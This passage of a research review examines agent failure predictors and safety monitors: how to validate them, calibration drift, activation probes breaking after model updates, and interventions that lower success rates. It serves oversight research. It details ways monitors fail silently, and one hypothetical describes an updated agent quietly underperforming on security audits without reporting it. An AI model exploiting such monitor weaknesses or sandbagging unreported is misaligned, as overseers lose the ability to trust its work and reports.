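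Real benchmarks have hundreds of tasks, so hardly any pairs come from the same task. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, such pairs made up less than 0.07% of the total, so ordering all of them perfectly instead of at random would add less than 0.0004 to the pooled AUROC. In 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

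Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested EarlyEval's features on 67,074 runs by one agent. Before the agent acted, the pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72. After one step, the AUROC within tasks was between 0.49 and 0.52. At the end of the run it was still below 0.58, while the pooled AUROC reached 0.77.

The within-task signal was stronger later in a run and for weaker agents. In a comparison of 17 models, the within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. A predictor that worked well on last year's agents may therefore detect fewer warning signs in a better agent's runs.

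This matters for EarlyEval because developers often use benchmarks to find out whether a new agent can do what older ones could not. If the predictor has mainly learned which tasks older agents fail, it may stop the new agent on the tasks where it has improved. Shi and colleagues ranked agents on TerminalBench using only the failure predictor, whose errors can only lower a score. Their results are consistent with this concern. When the model was new to the predictor, the average agent lost 2.0 points, but Claude Opus 4.5 in the OpenHands scaffold, one of the top three agents, lost 4.6.

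A predictor can distinguish successful from failed runs of the same task if it has examples from that task. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, studied tasks on which an agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. With about 33 finished runs of a task as examples, the best simple classifiers classified the other runs with an average AUROC of 0.77 to 0.95, depending on the model and benchmark. They also trained a network that needs only four successes and four failures from a new task. On runs of a model missing from its training data, the network's AUROC was about 0.80 after training on one other model and about 0.84 after training on two. On benchmarks missing from its training data, it did no better than an untrained network. These figures are for complete runs, so they do not show that outcomes can be predicted early enough to act on.

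### What a validation for a new agent should contain

*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) advises testers to use data that represent the intended setting. For EarlyEval, this means running the new agent in its own scaffold on the kinds of task it will do, while keeping the predictor's trees, scaling constants and thresholds unchanged.

As in the test of LeBet, the testers should let every run finish and only record where the predictor would have stopped it. They should also run each task several times, because a within-task AUROC requires both successes and failures on the same task.

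*Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models*, a systematic review, recommends first comparing the case mix and outcome rates of the old and new data, and prefers validators who did not develop the model. For an agent, the testers would compare its success rate and the difficulty of its tasks with those in the training data. They would then report, separately for success and failure predictions, the number of stops, the average probability, the share that were correct, and the gap between those last two figures with its interval. They should also test a simple predictor that is given the task but not the run. If the real predictor does no better, it is no more useful than a rating of task difficulty.

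The predictor may use only information available when it makes the prediction. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a failure predictor that simplifies runs into sequences of states. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt it and tested it a quarter of the way through each run, its AUROC was 0.63. But the quarter point depends on the run's final length, which is unknown until the run ends and is itself a clue to the outcome. When they instead tested it after a fixed number of turns, chosen to cover about as much of each run, its AUROC was 0.57.

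### What a small local check can settle

A developer can do much of this without extra runs by letting the new agent complete its first benchmark pass and recording what the predictor would have done. The developer gives up only the savings EarlyEval would have made on that pass.

Even a modest number of stops can reveal a badly miscalibrated predictor. Suppose it predicts success in 40 runs with an average probability of 96%. If only 31 succeed, the 95% interval for the true success rate is about 62% to 89%, so the predictor is almost certainly overconfident. If 38 succeed, the observed rate is close to the prediction, but the interval of 83% to 99% still allows a gap of 0.13 between predicted and true success rates, close to GPT-5 mini's corrected gap.

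A small check cannot show how accurate the predicted probabilities are across their whole range. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, of a perfectly calibrated model. Where the model predicted a 90% risk, the studies' estimates of the true risk ranged from about 60% to 100%. Riley and colleagues calculated that a proper validation of that model would need at least 949 patients.

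*Automata from Agent Traces* suggests that 16 to 160 labelled runs can be enough to use its predictor on a new agent system, based on how quickly the AUROC levelled off as the training data grew. The AUROC measures how well the predictor ranks runs pooled across tasks, so it is not evidence that a 95% probability is right 95% of the time, or that the predictor can distinguish two runs of the same task.

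However, the developer could use about 100 finished runs to measure the new agent's success rate to within roughly ten percentage points, which is enough for a rough version of Cao's correction. In the earlier example, where the training agents succeed 70% of the time, a measured rate of 50% could mean a true rate between 40% and 60%. The correction would then lower a stated 95% chance of success to between 84% and 92%. The developer could set a higher threshold to allow for this uncertainty, but a large error can remain after the correction, as it did for GPT-5 mini.

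Testing predictions of failure also takes many more runs than testing predictions of success. In Cao's data, about half of runs ended in a success stop and only 7% in a failure stop. Collecting 40 success stops would take about 80 runs, while collecting 40 failure stops would take about 560, more than a full pass over SWE-bench Verified. An overseer who wants warnings of failure therefore needs the larger test and has to decide how much of it to repeat when the agent changes.

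## Frozen monitors after the model underneath is updated

A month after a company validates a monitor for its agent, the developer may update the model the agent runs on. Medical researchers have long studied a slower form of this problem, calibration drift, in which a hospital keeps the same risk model while its patients and their treatment change.

### Calibration drift in hospital models

In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) used 2003 admissions to US Veterans Affairs hospitals to build seven models that predict whether a patient will suffer sudden kidney damage in hospital. They then tested the unchanged models on each of the next nine years. Discrimination remained stable, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75 throughout, but all seven increasingly overestimated the risk. In *There is no such thing as a validated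 prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) note that the share of patients with the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period.

EuroSCORE predicts a patient's risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. In Great Britain and Ireland in 2001, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By 2011, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died, so its overestimate of deaths had grown from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 2.7. Surgeons were operating on older patients, which raised the predictions, while better care probably lowered the death rate. EuroSCORE's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend, because sicker patients were still more likely to die.

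In the kidney study, overestimation grew over the years for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the neural network and the random forest, which averages many decision trees. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, concludes that regression models need more frequent checks. But in the same thesis, a penalised regression model that predicted deaths after admission drifted about as little as the random forest, so the type of model alone is a poor guide to how much it will drift.

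Drift in medicine can also be sudden. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examines a tool that Veterans Affairs uses to find patients at high risk of hospital admission or death. The tool's error rates worsened between 2016 and 2021, with pronounced changes during the COVID-19 pandemic. Davis and colleagues therefore advise hospitals to update a model when it drifts quickly, not only at scheduled times once or twice a year.

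### Shifting, rescaling and refitting

*A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) compares three repairs to a regression model, each changing more of the model than the last. Let *Z* be the sum of the model's weighted findings.

| Repair | New score | Numbers to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | *a* + *Z* | 1 |
| Rescale | *a* + *bZ* | 2 |
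| Refit | New weight for every finding | One per finding, plus the intercept |

Shifting the intercept multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. If the kidney injury rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2% and nothing else changed, the odds would fall by about a fifth, so a predicted risk of 20% would become about 16.5%. Rescaling also makes predictions more or less extreme. It is the same calculation as the Platt scaling in EarlyEval, the failure predictor from the previous section. As long as *b* is positive, neither repair changes the ranking of patients, so the AUROC stays the same and can't be used to check whether a model needs repair or whether the repair worked.

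Refitting can correct a finding whose meaning has changed, but it needs far more data. Vergouwe and colleagues describe a model that identifies slow-growing prostate cancers. Such cancers were present in 20% of the hospital patients used to develop the model, but in 49% of the 278 men from a screening programme to whom it was later applied. Its predictions for the screened men were much too low. Adding 2.58 to the score, which turns a 5% prediction into 41%, was enough to correct them. Refitting all seven weights also fitted the 278 men well, but the refitted model was overfitted, and its predictions for new patients would have been too extreme.

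To choose among the repairs, Vergouwe and colleagues first test whether the refitted model fits the new data significantly better than the original. If it doesn't, they keep the original. Otherwise they compare the refitted model with the shifted one and then the rescaled one, and use the first that the refitted model does not significantly improve on. This procedure chose the shift for the prostate model and refitting for a model of deaths after brain injury. In the brain injury data, the death rate had risen from 24% to 34%, but the intercept was still right because the findings used by the model already accounted for the rise. A changed outcome rate is therefore a reason to check calibration, but it does not prove that calibration has failed.

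Frequent small updates seem to work well. *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that frequent recalibration did better than the other strategies it compared. Applying the closed test every quarter led to no change in 12 of 24 quarters, an intercept shift in 3, rescaling in 4 and refitting in 5.

A hospital can look for drift by comparing a model's average prediction with the observed rate among recent patients. More sophisticated methods update the whole calibration curve with each new outcome and compare recent errors with older ones. When the recent errors are clearly larger, the software raises an alarm and discards the older cases, leaving recent cases suitable for repairing the model. All these methods need patient outcomes, and a hospital needs them for about 2,300 patients to have an 80% chance of noticing that a model predicts 7.7% when the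 true rate is 6.2%.

Outcomes can mislead once people act on a model's predictions. If doctors successfully treat the patients a model flags, fewer of them fall ill, and Van Calster and colleagues warn that the model may seem to overestimate the risk. Recalibrating it on those outcomes would lower the scores of people who need the treatment. An agent's overseer can avoid this by letting a random share of the flagged runs continue in an isolated copy of the system and recalibrating the monitor on their outcomes.

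### What an activation probe reads

The best evidence about monitors and model updates comes from activation probes. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them at each of its layers. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the activations at one layer. Most probes calculate a weighted sum,

score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,

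where the *h*s are the activations and the *w*s are weights learned from labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. The probe raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. It is cheap because the model has to calculate the activations anyway.

A probe is a monitor fitted to one version of a model, and its owner may leave it in place when the next version arrives. It is not a full surrogate, because a probe that detects harmful requests does not predict what an agent will do with them. Researchers can run the same prompts, with the same right answers, through both versions. This lets them separate the effect of the update from the effect of a change in the cases, which hospitals can rarely do.

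Probes may be more fragile than a failure predictor that reads the text of a run, because training can rearrange a model's activations without changing what it writes. The failure rates below are for probes, so they are not estimates for text-based monitors.

### AUROC after quantisation and fine-tuning

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two small open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then kept the probes unchanged while updating the models. Each probe looked for one of four things: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, or requests that the model should refuse. Each update was a form of either quantisation, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, or fine-tuning, which trains the model further. The fine-tuning used LoRA, which adds a small set of new weights and leaves the old ones unchanged.

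Duan tested all 2,520 available combinations of model, probe, update, layer and training sample, and counted a drop in AUROC of at least 0.05 as big.

| Update | Big drops | AUROC below 0.70 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (all methods) | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged into the model's weights | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 53.8% | 13.75% |

The number of test cells makes these figures look more precise than they are. Each update appears in 120 cells per model, because Duan tested four probes at six layers with five training samples each. Merging the LoRA weights into the model hardly changes it, and almost the same cells failed with and without merging. The fine-tuning results therefore come from eight separate training runs, four on each model. The gap between quantisation and fine-tuning is too wide for the small number of runs to explain,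 but another set of fine-tunes could give a rate far from 43%.

Probes for personal information had a big drop in 57% of cells, compared with 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusals. Some of the fine-tuning taught the models to remove personal information from text, which may have disturbed the activations that the personal-information probes read. But other fine-tuning taught the models about safety and refusals, and the refusal probes remained stable. An overseer therefore can't assume that a monitor will fail if training targets the behaviour it detects, or that it will keep working if training doesn't.

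After the update, the models usually still contained the information the old probes had been trained to detect, but in a different place. Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 cells, and the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUROC that the old ones had lost.

This suggested a repair that needs no labels, which Duan calls realignment. It runs a set of unlabelled prompts through the old and new models and fits a map that converts the new activations into their old equivalents. The old probe then reads the converted activations. Of the 216 cells in this test, 111 needed repair, and realignment repaired all of them. Recovering half of the lost AUROC counted as a repair, which is a lenient threshold, but the typical result was much better. Probes for personal information had an AUROC of 0.855 before the updates and 0.853 to 0.861 after realignment.

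### A steady AUROC with fifteen times the false alarms

Duan measured how well the probes ranked prompts, but an overseer also depends on the threshold for raising an alarm. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested whether that threshold still works after the model is updated. They trained probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold so that 1% of harmless prompts raised an alarm, and then replaced the model with another public version. They made 18 comparisons across 16 such updates, of which the table shows five.

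| Update | False alarms after ÷ before | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, base models | 3.2 | 42% → 57% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, chat models | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

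In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The ratio in the table is slightly higher because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data.) Suppose 100 of every 100,000 prompts are harmful. Before the update, the probe would catch about 40 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms. Afterwards it would catch 79 and raise about 15,100 false alarms, and staff would probably notice the extra work.

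The result in the fourth row is more dangerous. False alarms almost disappeared, which an overseer might welcome, but the probe missed 63% of harmful prompts instead of 26%, even though the AUROC moved by less than 0.005.

A uniform shift in scores can cause this. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that 1% of them exceed lies 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the new average, and about 9% of harmless prompts exceed it. A shift of about 1.3 standard deviations would produce a false-alarm rate of 15%. But if the scores of harmful prompts rise by the same amount, every harmful prompt that scored above a harmless one still does, so the AUROC does not change. If all scores instead fall by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate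 drops to 0.04% and the probe catches fewer harmful prompts, but the AUROC is still the same.

The false-alarm rate also depends on the spread of the scores. If the average stays the same but the standard deviation grows by 30%, the rate rises from 1% to 3.7%. Shire and Kim estimated the change in the rate from the new average and standard deviation of the harmless scores, and came within a factor of 1.5 of the true change in 57 of 63 comparisons. In the 22 comparisons where the rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5, their calculation came that close in 17, while one that used only the average did so in 9.

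A stricter threshold makes the relative change in the false-alarm rate larger. The same shift of one standard deviation multiplies a 1% rate by nine but a 5% rate by only about five. In Shire and Kim's data, the Mistral update in the first row multiplied a 5% rate by 5.2. Monitors for rare events need strict thresholds, so they are especially vulnerable to these shifts.

### How common the problem is

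The false-alarm rate at least doubled or halved in 11 of the 18 comparisons. Eight of those 11 were among the nine comparisons in which the old model was a base model, which its developer had not yet trained to follow instructions. In most of these, the new model was the chat version. Few companies would make that change underneath a working monitor. Shire and Kim also gave the chat models plain text without the markers they normally receive, which may have added to the shift.

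The other nine comparisons are closer to ordinary practice. The rate at least doubled in two of them and halved in one. In both cases where it doubled, the text around the user's prompt had changed along with the model. The verdict changed in three of the nine comparisons when the probe read activations only at the last position instead of averaging them over the user's message. These results suggest that an update can shift a monitor's threshold badly, but the study cannot show how often a routine update will do so.

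A monitor's false alarm rate can also stay fairly steady on ordinary prompts while rising sharply on difficult ones. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, two small Microsoft models, false alarms rose by only 17% on ordinary harmless prompts but more than doubled on harmless prompts that sound dangerous. An overseer whose users often ask about medicines or computer security would need to test such prompts separately.

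Shire and Kim also fine-tuned one Mistral model themselves. At the worst layer, 25 training steps on a safety dataset raised the false-alarm rate to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for a general dataset. More training did not make the damage worse. They did each training run only once, so the exact figures could be due to chance, but the check is still needed after a short safety update.

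### What this changes in Duan's criteria and repair

None of the 18 monitors had gone stale by Duan's criteria, because every AUROC was still high and none had fallen by 0.05. Shire and Kim also examined 156 cases by splitting the nine base-model comparisons by layer. A rule based on Duan's two AUROC limits flagged about 2% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or fallen by at least half.

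Scoring the stored harmless prompts again with the updated model and counting the alarms identified 94% of the monitors that the update had broken and correctly cleared 89% of the others. This check needs no new labels. But with 1,000 stored prompts, a 1% alarm rate means about ten alarms, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. With 5,000 prompts, the range narrows to about 0.7% to 1.3%.

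A similarly simple repair is to set a new threshold using the stored prompts, which brought the average false-alarm rate to within 2% of its target in all nine base-model comparisons. This resembles shifting the intercept of a medical prediction model, since it moves the cut-off without changing the ranking. It may not restore the old detection rate. With the new threshold, the probe on the Mistral chat model caught 35% of harmful prompts, compared with 40% before the update. The stored prompts must also resemble what users currently send.

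Realignment was less reliable for this purpose. Duan does not specify how to fit the map, so Shire and Kim tried two methods on 27 comparisons, the 18 described above and nine with their own fine-tunes. The false-alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 comparisons with one method and in 13 with the other. This does not contradict Duan's result, because the AUROC of these probes had not needed repair, but someone who realigns a probe still has to check its threshold.

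Duan's tests are still needed to detect probes that no longer rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, which a new threshold cannot fix. This happened to many of the probes for personal information. The two papers' results also differ on how often fine-tuning causes this. The median fall in AUROC after LoRA was 0.037 in Duan's data and about 0.009 in Shire and Kim's nine fine-tunes. They used different models, data and amounts of training, and nobody has established which of these differences matters.

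### When the agent's behaviour changes

In these experiments, the right answer for each prompt stayed the same and only the model's activations changed. An update can also change the behaviour that a surrogate is supposed to predict. Suppose a coding agent completes 16% of a set of hard tasks, whether the instructions describe the work as speeding up a product or auditing its security. After an update, it still completes 16% of the tasks described as product work but only 10% of those described as a security audit, and its reports do not mention the difference.

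Someone building a surrogate from the old version's runs to predict how much of a task the agent will complete would have no reason to take the framing into account. If the new tasks were split evenly between the two framings, the updated agent would complete about 13% of the items overall. Recalibrating the surrogate to predict 13% would make it correct on average, but it would still predict too much completion for security audits and too little for product work.

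None of the three medical repairs would help, because even refitting only reweights the findings already in the model. The builders would have to discover that framing matters and add it.

To discover it, they would have to give the new version matched tasks that differ only in their framing. For an 80% chance of distinguishing a 10% rate from a 16% rate, they would need about 490 independent items under each framing, and more if several items come from the same task.

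### When to revalidate

Duan recommends rechecking monitors by default after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantisation. The other cases add triggers for rechecking that don't involve changes to the weights.

| Change | Check before relying on the monitor again |
|---|---|
| New release or any fine-tuning | False alarms on ordinary cases, detection on known bad ones, and matched tasks for behaviour that may have changed |
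| Quantisation | The first two of these, on a smaller sample |
| New system prompt, tools or input format | The same as for a new release |
| Different users, tasks or success rate | Predicted against observed rates on recent cases |
| No known change | A small random sample of labelled cases, all the time |

A probe's owner can retest it on old prompts because the updated model produces new activations for them. A failure predictor that reads the text of a run will give an old run the same score as before, however the agent has changed, so its owner has to collect new runs from the updated agent, much as they would for a different agent.

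If there are too many monitors to recheck, Duan suggests using a model to predict which ones an update is likely to damage, based on information available beforehand. Rechecking the top 30% of cells in the model's ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than rechecking the same share under a simpler ranking. Duan recommends using the model only to decide the order of the checks. Because it predicts falls in AUROC, a monitor whose threshold had moved could still rank last.

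### What sequential monitoring can guarantee with few labels

The last row of the table covers unannounced changes. LeBet's method of accumulating evidence limits false alarms from repeated checks within a single run, and similar mathematics can monitor a stream of cases.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many labels from another model, which acts as a judge. In the simplest version, the estimated error rate is

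judge's rate on unlabelled cases + (true rate on labelled cases − judge's rate on labelled cases).

Suppose the judge marks 8% of the unlabelled cases as errors, and marks 9% of the labelled cases as errors when the true figure is 12%. The estimate is then 8 + (12 − 9) = 11%. This correction removes the judge's bias on average, so the method is valid even with a poor judge, though a good one makes the estimate more precise. The monitor raises an alarm when there is high confidence that the average error rate since the start is above the original rate plus a tolerance the overseer chose.

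The guarantee limits the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long the monitor runs and however the tasks change. Zhang and colleagues set this limit at 25% in most of their experiments. A lower limit would mean later alarms. The guarantee requires the labelled cases to be a random sample, so it no longer holds if people label only the runs that already look suspicious.

There is no guarantee that the alarm will come quickly. In one experiment, a small language model answered questions, with one human label and 15 unlabelled answers at each step. The questions became harder at step 200, and the average error rate passed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 500, by which time the overseer would have collected about 300 human labels since the change. With human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530, so adding the judge saved only about 30 labels.

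Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole history. Suppose the error rate rises by 20 percentage points and the tolerance is 5. If the rise comes after 100 good steps, the true average passes the limit about 33 steps later, but if it comes after 1,000, this takes about 333 steps. The overseer should therefore restart the monitor at every known update, though each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

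A single average would also hide a decline in only one kind of work, such as the security audits in the invented case. To notice such a decline, the overseer has to monitor each kind of work separately. If the overseer splits a 5% limit on false alarms evenly among ten kinds of work, each gets 0.5%, and the labels have to be split among them too.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, writes that a deployed model's interactions depend on each other, because users react to its answers and tools feed results back to it. Sampling whole runs is therefore safer than sampling single steps. Xie also lists possible responses to an alarm: recalibration, an audit, human review, a switch to a fallback, or suspension of the feature. Guarantees from before the change may also have to be suspended until they are rebuilt with data from the new version.

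## Failure predictors that are accurate and can still do harm

A monitor can make an agent worse even if its ranking and threshold stay valid through every update. Acting on its alarms can rescue a failing run, but it can also waste effort on a hopeless one or ruin one that was going well. Two research groups measured these effects on language-model agents in 2026, and medical statisticians have explained why ordinary accuracy checks can miss them.

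### An accurate monitor that lowered success rates

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, trained a small language model on 7,636 steps from question-answering and assistant tasks to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Its AUROC was 0.94 on 1,372 samples from tasks that were not in its training data.

When the predicted risk passed 60%, the monitor stepped in, up to three times per run. It either undid the agent's last action and let the agent try again (a rollback), or let the action stand and added a warning. The researchers tried both methods with raw and with recalibrated probabilities, which makes four settings. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

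| Tasks | Agent | No monitor | Best setting | Worst setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA: 100 questions that each need several facts | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA: 30 assistant tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
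| ALFWorld: 202 simulated household tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

The monitor never improved results on the first two sets of tasks. It helped a little on the household tasks, where the agents nearly always failed, so there were few successes to lose. The largest gain, 2.8 percentage points, came from the best of four settings and was smaller than the 4 points the experiment could reliably detect.

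On HotPotQA, the monitor ruined only runs that the agent, left alone, answered correctly almost at once. When asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, for example, the agent could answer immediately, but the monitor interrupted it. The agent then began to search, which triggered another interruption, and it ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax, the share of runs with no answer rose from 3% to 46%.

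The AUROC of 0.94 is less impressive than it looks, because the samples came from only 21 tasks and each step was labeled with the outcome of its whole run. The monitor may mainly have learned to tell hard tasks from easy ones, as other failure predictors did. Its operating point was also poor. In one batch of 100 questions, it stepped in at least three times in 78 of Qwen's runs, although only 42 would have failed without it. So it must have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded.

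Qwen did worse with the monitor than alone at every threshold from 40% to 90%. Its success rate was 51% when the monitor triggered rollbacks and 49% when rollbacks happened at random moments at the same overall rate. That difference could easily be due to chance.

The agents also reacted very differently to interruption. With raw probabilities, the monitor intervened about as often for GLM (2.5 times per run) as for MiniMax (2.8 times). GLM lost at most 3 points on HotPotQA, while MiniMax lost 26 to 29. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that an agent's response to correction matters more than the monitor's accuracy. Three agents are a small sample for this conclusion, and the monitor was also least accurate for MiniMax, with an AUROC of 0.90 against 0.97 and 0.98 for the others. But that difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain MiniMax's much larger loss.

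Even if the monitor had predicted failure perfectly and rolled back only the HotPotQA runs that were going to fail, success would have risen by only 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Running the agent twice and always picking the better result would have gained 7 to 11 points, though this takes twice as many runs and needs a perfect judge. The 11-point gain for Qwen means that about a quarter of its failed runs would have succeeded on a plain second attempt, which suggests that some of the "rescues" were luck. A more helpful intervention than rollback could achieve larger gains.

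### The trade-off on 100 runs

Suppose that 30 of 100 runs would fail if left alone. A monitor flags 27 (90%) of these and also flags 7 (10%) of the 70 runs that would succeed. Intervening rescues 20% of the 27 failing runs it reaches, a gain of 5.4 successes. If intervening also ruins half of the 7 falsely flagged runs, the net gain is 1.9 successes (5.4 − 3.5). If it ruins 90% of them, the same predictions lead to a net loss of 0.9 (5.4 − 6.3). A perfect predictor would gain 6 successes, because intervening would rescue only 20% of the 30 failing runs.

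In general,

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *p* is the agent's failure rate without the monitor, *r* is the share of failures that become successes, and *d* is the share of successes that become failures. Stepping in helps only if *p* is greater than *d*/(*r* + *d*). In the example, *r* is 5.4/30, or 18%, and *d* is 3.5/70, or 5%, so the agent must fail more than 22% of the time for the monitor to help.

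A useful monitor can therefore become harmful when the agent improves. If only 10 of the 100 runs would fail and the monitor's error rates stay the same, it raises 9 correct alarms and 9 false ones. Acting on those alarms rescues 1.8 runs and ruins 4.5.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating the three rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks, with and without the monitor. In their pilot on household tasks, the estimates were 12% for *r* and 56% for *d*, so the break-even failure rate was 82%. Qwen's failure rate was above that, at 89%, and the pilot correctly predicted a gain. But an agent with that failure rate succeeds on only five or six of 50 tasks, so a 50-task pilot gives a very rough estimate of *d*.

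### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers weigh correct and false alarms with a measure called net benefit, which *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* gives as

net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

TP and FP are the numbers of correct and false alarms among *n* cases. The threshold *t* is the risk at which acting and not acting are equally good, and *t*/(1 − *t*) is the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a correct one. For the ovarian tumour model ADNEX, a threshold of 10% makes this ratio 1/9.

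A decision curve plots a model's net benefit over a range of reasonable thresholds and compares it with two simple policies, treating everyone and treating no one. Van Calster and colleagues report that ADNEX had a higher net benefit than both policies at every threshold from 5% to 40%. The table makes the same comparison for the monitor in the example.

| Threshold *t* | Weight of a false alarm | Monitor | Step in on every run | Never step in |
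|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.262 | 0.222 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.200 | −0.400 | 0 |
| 71% | 2.5 | 0.095 | −1.450 | 0 |
| 82% | 4.5 | −0.045 | −2.850 | 0 |

The last two rows match the two cases above. If a correct alarm gains 0.2 successes on average and a false one loses 0.5, the weight is 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. A net benefit of 0.095 is then equivalent to 9.5 correct alarms per 100 runs, and multiplying 9.5 by 0.2 gives the gain of 1.9 successes. With a weight of 4.5, the same calculation gives the loss of 0.9 successes.

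Any validation study can report net benefit, because calculating it requires only the monitor's predictions, the outcomes and an honest estimate of the weight. But it gives every correct alarm the same value, even though some failing runs are much easier to rescue than others.

### Intervention value

In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) separately estimate the expected outcome of each action the overseer could take. The advantage of stepping in is the expected outcome after stepping in minus the expected outcome if the agent continues. A failure predictor estimates only what happens if the agent continues.

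Suppose success scores 1, failure −1 and quitting 0, and handing the run to a stronger agent subtracts 0.05 from the score. Two runs each have an 82% risk of failure, so letting either one continue has an expected score of 0.18 − 0.82 = −0.64. The stronger agent would succeed 90% of the time in run A, where the original agent has overlooked an object, but only 10% of the time in run B, where the original agent has used up something it needs.

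| Action | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Hand over | 0.75 | −0.85 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 |

The overseer should hand over run A and quit run B, but a rule based on the failure score has to treat them alike because their scores are equal. Recalibration cannot help, because equal scores stay equal and the ranking doesn't change. Any threshold on the new scores selects the same runs as some threshold on the old ones.

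Zhang and colleagues found many such pairs in ALFWorld. Among states with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was the best action in 46% and quitting in 48%, and the two kinds of state were mixed all along the scale. For another score, based on confidence, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but did not improve the decisions.

To find the best action, the researchers replayed each run to a chosen step, checked that the replay matched the original, then carried out every option from there and recorded the results. They trained predictors on these results and measured regret, which is how much worse the chosen action turned out than the best one available. The predictors used the same 26 inputs, type of model and method of setting thresholds, and differed only in the quantity they learned to predict.

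| What the predictor learned | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether the run fails if the agent continues | 0.51 |
| Value of continuing | 0.45 |
| Advantage of handing over | 0.15 |
| Whether handing over succeeds | 0.12 |
| Value of handing over | 0.09 |
| Values of continuing and of handing over, as two predictions | 0.07 |

The advantage alone did worse than the value of handing over because the overseer could also quit. If continuing and handing over are both bad, the overseer can't tell from the difference between their values that quitting is better.

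The stronger agent in this test was an idealised expert, which made handing over unusually valuable. The researchers then used a real model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, as the stronger agent on 300 new household tasks. Handing over whenever the failure score was high led to handovers in 48% of runs and success in 37%. A controller trained on the results of each action handed over 35% of runs and succeeded in 45%. Handing over every run led to success in 40%.

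The controller in this online test also received more detailed inputs than the failure-score rule, so the new training target may not explain the whole gain. Under the paper's scoring, the controller did only 0.03 better than quitting every task at the start. A company that minds failure less would value the controller's successes more highly.

Gains were smaller elsewhere. In ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, regret fell from 0.245 to 0.169. In GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it fell from 0.423 to 0.394, and in HotPotQA from 0.436 to 0.417, which could be chance. For these last two, the only intervention was asking the same model to check its answer and try again. When the intervention instead supplied the correct answer, the gain in GSM8K rose from about 0.03 to 0.13, but the gain in HotPotQA hardly changed. Choosing when to intervene makes little difference if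 interventions seldom help, or if the failure score already separates the cases well enough.

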